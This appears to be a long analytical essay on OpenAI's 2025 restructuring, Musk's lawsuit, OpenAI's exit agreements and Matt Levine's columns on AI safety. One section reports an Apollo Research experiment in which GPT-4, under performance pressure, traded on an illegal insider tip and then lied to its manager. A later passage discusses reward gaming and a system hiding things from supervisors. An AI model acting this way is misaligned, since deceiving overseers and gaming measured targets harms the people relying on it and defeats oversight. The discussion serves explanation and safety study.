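OpenAI completed the exchange on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received stock worth about $130 billion and a right to more if the for-profit reaches a valuation milestone (Taylor, 2025, *Built to benefit everyone*). This stake was about 26 percent of the company. Microsoft received about 27 percent, worth $135 billion, and kept access to OpenAI's technology through 2032 (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake*). The deal also removed the caps on Microsoft's returns, according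 to GeekWire. No column by Levine on the completed deal has turned up, but his waterfall can be used to judge it.

Microsoft's stake implies that the whole company is worth about $500 billion. At that value, Levine's waterfall would give Microsoft 27.5 percent, almost exactly what it received. It would give the nonprofit 47 percent, but the nonprofit received 26 percent, which looks like a very bad bargain for it.

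But the waterfall leaves out later investors' claims, which make a large difference. OpenAI and Microsoft's joint statement put Microsoft's stake at 32.5 percent before the recent funding rounds, which suggests that the new investors held about 17 percent of the company. That leaves roughly $415 billion for everyone in the old waterfall. Under the caps from the trial record, the nonprofit's old claim on that amount would be about $146 billion before any annual increase in the caps and $92 billion after one. The nonprofit received $130 billion, which is between the two, so the price was defensible by Levine's crude method.

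The nonprofit mostly gave up the chance of a much larger payout. It now gets about a quarter of every dollar of profit, including the early dollars that would previously have gone almost entirely to others. At lifetime profits of $157 billion, a 26 percent stake is worth $41 billion, compared with less than $3 billion under Levine's waterfall. At $1 trillion, the stake is worth $260 billion, whereas the old claim would have paid about $730 billion with the caps at their 2023 level, or about $330 billion if every claim had grown for five years. In 2019, OpenAI told its investors to expect value far beyond what it would owe them. If the board still believed this, it gave up a great deal for a safer payout, although the right to extra stock gives some of it back.

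Control rights changed much less. The attorneys general of California and Delaware approved the restructuring, and Bret Taylor, who chairs the nonprofit's board, testified that the board still controls both the foundation and the public benefit corporation. An ordinary shareholder with 26 percent could not control the company against the wishes of the other shareholders, so the nonprofit's power still comes from the company's governing documents, as it did in 2023.

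It is harder to judge how independently the nonprofit uses that power. Luciano-Adams reported that all but one of its directors also sit on the board of the company they are supposed to oversee. Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff asked which of the two was really controlling the other. Nadella also vetted candidates for the new board in November 2023. He objected to Diane Greene, formerly of Google Cloud, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors, and suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who later joined. According to GeekWire, he testified that the board could have ignored him. It legally could have, but most of OpenAI's staff had just threatened to leave for Microsoft.

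### Musk's lawsuit

Musk first sued OpenAI in a California state court at the end of February 2024. Levine covered the case on 1 March in "OpenAI Isn't Open Enough for Elon". Musk wanted OpenAI to release GPT-4's source code, end Microsoft's exclusive rights and stop its for-profit work, according to a summary of the column, *A look at Elon Musk's claims in his OpenAI lawsuit*. Levine also discussed the suit that month on the Bloomberg podcast *Elon, Inc.* Musk withdrew the case that summer and filed a new one in federal court in August 2024. The new case went to trial in April 2026. No column by Levine on the trial was found.

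Musk's lawyers argued that his $38 million in donations had created a charitable trust, a legal duty to use the money for its intended purpose, and that OpenAI had broken it by pursuing profit. They asked the court to award up to $134 billion to the nonprofit, remove Altman and Brockman, and undo the conversion, according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. His lead lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop takes over and sells the Picassos, the Daily Journal reported. OpenAI's lawyers answered that the donations had no conditions and that the company had needed to restructure to compete.

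The comparison with the museum is imperfect because the nonprofit kept control and received a stake that is defensible given the October 2025 figures. Molo's complaint is stronger against the earlier agreements with Microsoft, under which the caps were to rise every year at the charity's expense.

Musk also had to show that he was entitled to sue. Sam Brunson, who teaches nonprofit law at Loyola University Chicago, told Fortune (2026) that the threshold question was whether a donor can sue when a charity changes course. Donors usually cannot, because that is a matter for state attorneys general. Musk's own $97 billion bid became a problem too, because a jury might wonder why he had tried to buy a charity's assets if he thought nobody should be able to. On 30 April his lawyers accidentally opened the way for evidence about the bid by failing to object to a document, according to *OpenAI Judge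 Pauses Trial To Probe Musk Attys On $97B Bid* (Atkins, 2026).

On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had known about OpenAI's conduct before 5 August 2021, more than three years before he sued (Swift and Miller, 2026, *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial*). The judge agreed and dismissed the claims as too late. OpenAI had announced the capped-profit company and Microsoft's first investment in 2019, and had given Microsoft an exclusive licence to its model GPT-3 in 2020. Nadella testified that Musk had not contacted him to object to either Microsoft deal.

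The jury answered only the verdict form's questions about timing, according to The Decoder (2026), so neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to avoid "a precedent to loot charities", the Washington Examiner reported. His antitrust claims were still open, and on 26 May his lawyers were preparing both the appeal and a possible second phase of the trial on those claims, according to *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* (Swift, 2026).

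## How did he explain AI safety to finance readers, and who used his account?

Musk's lawsuit was about whether OpenAI had kept its promises. Levine's readers also needed to know why a company would promise to hold back a profitable technology. The reason was a fear of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. Levine usually explained misalignment through misconduct that people in finance already knew about.

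### The insider-trading robot

His column of 29 November 2023 opened with an experiment by Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception. They had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, run a simulated trading account under pressure to perform. Then they gave it an illegal tip about a company called Linear Group. The model traded on the tip, then lied to its manager after reasoning privately about what to say.

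Levine loved the choice of insider trading as the crime. He pointed out that researchers cannot easily or safely simulate a situation in which a language model might murder someone, but they can code up a trading game. He called the result "a very human form of AI misalignment" and recalled that not everyone at SAC Capital, a hedge fund that pleaded guilty to insider trading in 2013, had resisted the same pressure. The model's technique disappointed him. He thought a really clever AI would buy shares of similar companies instead, because those trades are harder to connect to a tip.

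The experiment showed that one model, now long outdated, would deceive its supervisor in a situation the researchers had designed to tempt it. It did not measure how often models do this in ordinary use. Levine also joked that machines infinitely smarter than people might settle for insider trading, buy yachts and never bother to enslave anyone. The joke is less useful, because a machine that can hide a trade from its manager can hide other things too, and safety researchers worry about the concealment.

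Later in the same column he turned to bank scandals. In one common kind, a bank presses its staff to make money, which is hard, so they cheat. Levine wrote that these employees were "much like the insider trading AI". In another kind, the bank sets a target that usually goes along with making money, and the staff find an easy way to hit it without making any. Wells Fargo, for example, wanted more revenue and more loyal customers, so it rewarded bankers for selling each customer extra products, and they opened millions of accounts that customers had not asked for. When the bank told managers to interview diverse candidates, some held interviews for jobs they had already filled.

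Levine compared the AI only with the first group, but the Wells Fargo case is the better introduction to misalignment. Developers reward a model for something they can measure, such as a high rating from a human judge, because they cannot directly reward honesty or helpfulness. Training then favours whatever earns the rating. Levine had described much the same problem at Facebook in a column of 23 September 2021. Facebook's algorithm was built to maximise engagement, and vicious, polarising posts turned out to work best. He conceded that this account probably exaggerated the algorithm's role and understated that of its users.

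The comparison with bankers has limits. A Wells Fargo banker who opened a fake account knew what the bank really wanted, and would probably have stopped if the bank had changed the bonus. A model may have learned the wrong goal, and explaining the right one may not help. Bank fraud also tends to leave traces that supervisors can understand. Levine noted that if loan officers report that every applicant declined to state their race, someone eventually notices. Supervisors may have more trouble catching a system that has information about how they check its work.

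### Insurance and securities fraud

Levine has a running joke that some odd feature of the legal or financial system will save humanity from AI. His candidates include insurance requirements, copyright law and the American ban on onion futures.

In October 2025, Levine (2025) framed AI safety as an insurance problem in *AI Insurance Is Expensive*, asking who would pay if AI went rogue and wiped out humanity. He admitted that the question was not quite well formed, because nobody would be left to sue. The joke points to a real weakness in relying on liability to make companies careful. A company worth $500 billion can lose no more than that, whether it does $500 billion of damage or ten times as much. Insurers can price ordinary accidents and require precautions, but the fear of lawsuits does least to discourage the largest risks.

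In February 2026 Levine combined the joke with another of his regular themes, "everything is securities fraud". When a public company does something bad, shareholders can usually claim that it misled them by not disclosing it. His Bloomberg column *Musk Mars Merger, Maybe* (2026) applied this to a whistleblower's complaint about Google, reported by The Washington Post. A former employee alleged that Google had helped an Israeli military contractor analyse drone video in 2024, when its published principles ruled out using AI for weapons. Google had repeated those principles in federal filings, so the employee told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial markets regulator, that the company had misled investors. Levine joked that if this did stop the killer robots, he would expect a share of the Nobel Peace Prize.

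The theory usefully lets a regulator enforce a voluntary safety promise. But it also gives a cautious company a reason to promise less, since nobody can accuse a company of breaking a policy it never published. And it protects investors, who may be happy with the broken promise. If OpenAI put profits ahead of its mission and made its investors rich, they would have no loss to sue over. The public would have the grievance, and the state attorneys general would have to act on it.

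Levine returned to the nonprofit's purpose in *No SpaceX in the S&P* (June 2026). He asked how anyone without a robot would pay for food if AI really did take over all economic activity. For a while, he wrote, a "semi-plausible" answer was to trust Altman and his nonprofit board to give everything away. But OpenAI now had more competition and had become "rapaciously capitalist, so never mind".

His own suggestion was "universal basic index fund ownership", in which everyone would own funds that hold all the big public companies, some of which would capture the profits from AI. The column was about an obstacle to this. S&P Dow Jones Indices had just refused to waive its rules for the S&P 500, which require a company to have been public for a year and to be profitable. SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic were all moving towards going public, so funds that follow the index might have to wait years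 to buy them.

An index fund pays people in proportion to what they have saved, so it would do little for someone who lives on wages and loses their job. The original profit cap was at least aimed at that problem, because it sent the largest gains to a charity for everyone's benefit. Levine's "never mind" also goes a little too far, since the nonprofit came out of the 2025 restructuring with about 26 percent of the company. By then, politicians were looking at similar ideas. The column quotes a report by the news site Notus that Altman had proposed to President Trump that AI companies give the government some of their shares, possibly to pay for a dividend to every household. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the government to take half.

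### Danger as a reason to keep control

Willison posted another of Levine's remarks on his blog on 21 June 2024. Levine wrote that OpenAI was founded to build AGI safely, away from outside commercial pressure, and that every so often "it shoots out a new AI firm" whose mission is to build AGI safely, "free of the commercial pressures at OpenAI". Sutskever had announced his new company, Safe Superintelligence, that week. Former OpenAI employees had founded Anthropic three years earlier.

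The pattern arises because the work is expensive. A group that leaves OpenAI to escape its investors still needs computers and researchers, so it has to find investors of its own. Anthropic raised billions from large companies, and by June 2026 it was preparing to sell shares to the public, as was OpenAI. A new firm can choose gentler terms or more patient backers, and it starts without its predecessor's existing commitments. But each departure also adds a competitor, and competition is one of the pressures the founders wanted to escape.

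Some founders have tried to make sure that investors cannot interfere. In *AI Builds Some Pyramids*, Levine (2026) gave two reasons why the founders of AI companies care so much about keeping control. All technology founders love control, he wrote, but AI founders also believe they are creating something uniquely powerful and dangerous, and don't want it to fall into the wrong hands. He suggested that those hands might belong to BlackRock, the giant asset manager that holds shares on behalf of millions of savers. He quoted Musk, who did not "feel comfortable building a robot army" if investors could throw him out on the advice of ISS, a firm that recommends how shareholders should vote.

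OpenAI's founders started from the same belief and chose nearly the opposite arrangement, a charity whose board could dismiss the chief executive. The danger of the technology is a reason to be careful about who controls it, but it does not show that the founder should. A founder may understand the technology better than a fund manager and care more about the long run, but if a founder with permanent control turns out to be reckless, nobody can remove them.

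It is hard to tell a sincere founder from one who just likes being in charge, because both will say the technology is dangerous. A better test is whether the founder will accept supervision from a non-investor, such as a regulator or an independent board. Musk's complaint about ISS does not show whether he would, since ISS advises shareholders.

### What OpenAI asked of departing staff

OpenAI also had a way to control what former employees said. On 17 May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or admit that the agreement existed. In the passage that Willison (2024) posted the same day, Piper wrote that anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the ownership stake they had already earned. For many people this stake was worth millions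 of dollars.

OpenAI had asked departing staff for such promises since at least 2017, according to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a forum post written to identify former employees who were free to speak. According to the post, signers also took on unlimited personal liability for any harm their later statements did to OpenAI's finances or reputation.

Companies often pay departing employees for their silence, and an employee who turns down an offer of three months' salary is no worse off than before. OpenAI was threatening to reclaim pay that people had already earned, so anyone who refused stood to lose money, and the amount rose with the company's value. The rise in OpenAI's valuation during 2023 could have tripled the penalty for speaking without any change to the contract. The earliest employees, who probably knew the most, would generally have had the most to lose.

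*OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* presents Piper's report alongside Altman's reply that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. This may well be true, but if the threat worked, OpenAI did not have to carry it out. Mowshowitz (2024) writes in *OpenAI: Fallout* that everyone signed until a researcher named Daniel Kokotajlo refused.

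Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, went through the documents Piper published. OpenAI gave some people seven days to sign, although their original contracts allowed sixty, and its lawyer discouraged one of them from consulting an attorney. OpenAI said its executives had noticed the problem in February and started to fix it in April. But Piper found the same language in papers dated 29 April and signed by Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer. Altman had signed the incorporation documents that allowed the company to take equity back.

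Mowshowitz also reported the best defense of OpenAI, which came from a person who drafts such agreements for a living. This person said that employees who receive equity should expect to promise not to disparage the company, but thought that seven days was unacceptable. The person also did not think a company could treat a routine "release of claims", in which a departing employee gives up the right to sue, as a lifelong ban on criticism.

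OpenAI gave way within a week of Piper's report. On 23 May it told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed, and it released most of them from the ban on criticising the company, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It did not release people whose agreements also stopped OpenAI from criticising them.

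The company still had a good deal of power. OpenAI's units did not trade on any exchange, and the company was unlikely to pay dividends for years, so staff could get cash from them only through tender offers that OpenAI arranged. Mowshowitz called this the "ace in the hole". A former employee excluded from every offer would keep the units but could not sell them.

Mowshowitz also suggested that the firing of Altman might have lasted if former employees had been free to describe how he ran the company. That is possible, since the board badly needed people to back up its complaint. But the exit terms did not stop the directors from explaining themselves, and the strongest pressure on them came from current staff who wanted Altman back. The terms more clearly damaged outside supervision, because regulators, journalists and any director who did not trust management lost the people best placed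 to tell them what was going on.

No column by Levine on the threat to vested equity has turned up. He wrote about a related problem on 15 July 2024, after whistleblowers complained to the SEC about OpenAI's employment agreements. They alleged that the agreements made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC, and that OpenAI required employees to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities and made them give up government whistleblower rewards.

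Levine (2024), in *OpenAI Might Have Lucrative NDAs*, repeated his joke about what may be the easiest lucrative job in finance. A new hire at a hedge fund is given a contract that forbids disclosing the fund's secrets unless the law requires it. The employee signs it, circles that sentence in red, and mails the contract to the SEC. The SEC fines the fund $10 million and pays the employee $3 million, and the employee keeps the job because firing them would be illegal. The joke relies on a rule that companies may not discourage people from reporting to the SEC, which the SEC enforces even when nobody has been silenced. Finance firms learned to write an exception for such reports into their contracts, but a technology company with ordinary Silicon Valley paperwork might not have one.

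In Levine's example, the contract meant to keep an employee quiet becomes evidence that the employee can take to the SEC for a possible reward. That prospect is less attractive to a former OpenAI researcher with $3 million of vested equity, who would be risking a stake already earned for a reward that might never come. The SEC pays only for information that is reported to it and leads to penalties of more than $1 million. A researcher who instead warned the public that OpenAI was being careless would earn nothing, and in early 2024 would also have expected to lose the equity.

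### Who quoted him

Levine's account of OpenAI spread quickly, mostly among journalists and bloggers. Fortune quoted him on the board's rights and the investors' money, and John Gruber recommended the annotated chart. Both used Levine because he had explained a confusing situation briefly and clearly, and neither was trying to influence a decision at OpenAI.

Short quotations could also leave out Levine's argument. Willison quoted only the story of the investors and their capped return from the column of 20 November 2023. Willison labelled it a hypothetical, but a reader who saw only that might conclude that Levine thought the investors were helpless, when Levine stressed the power of their money in the same column.

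Zvi Mowshowitz made the most substantial use of Levine's work, in October 2025, when he attacked OpenAI's restructuring as a theft from the nonprofit. He wrote that Levine had "estimated" the old profit cap at about $272 billion. The figure was actually the profit needed to reach a cap for Microsoft that Levine had assumed purely as an illustration, so the column was a much weaker source than the word "estimated" suggests. This did little harm to his argument, because testimony at Musk's trial later came close to the same number, but Mowshowitz could not have known that when he wrote.

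His article also came too late to affect the deal. Delaware's attorney general had already issued a statement of no action, and California's had signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI. No public evidence shows that either official relied on Levine, or that his columns changed the mind of a director, an investor or a judge. By comparison, OpenAI changed its policy six days after Piper reported on the exit terms. She had obtained documents that the company wanted to keep private, whereas Levine mostly explained facts that were already public. Levine's column on OpenAI's agreements appeared almost two months after the company had released its former staff.
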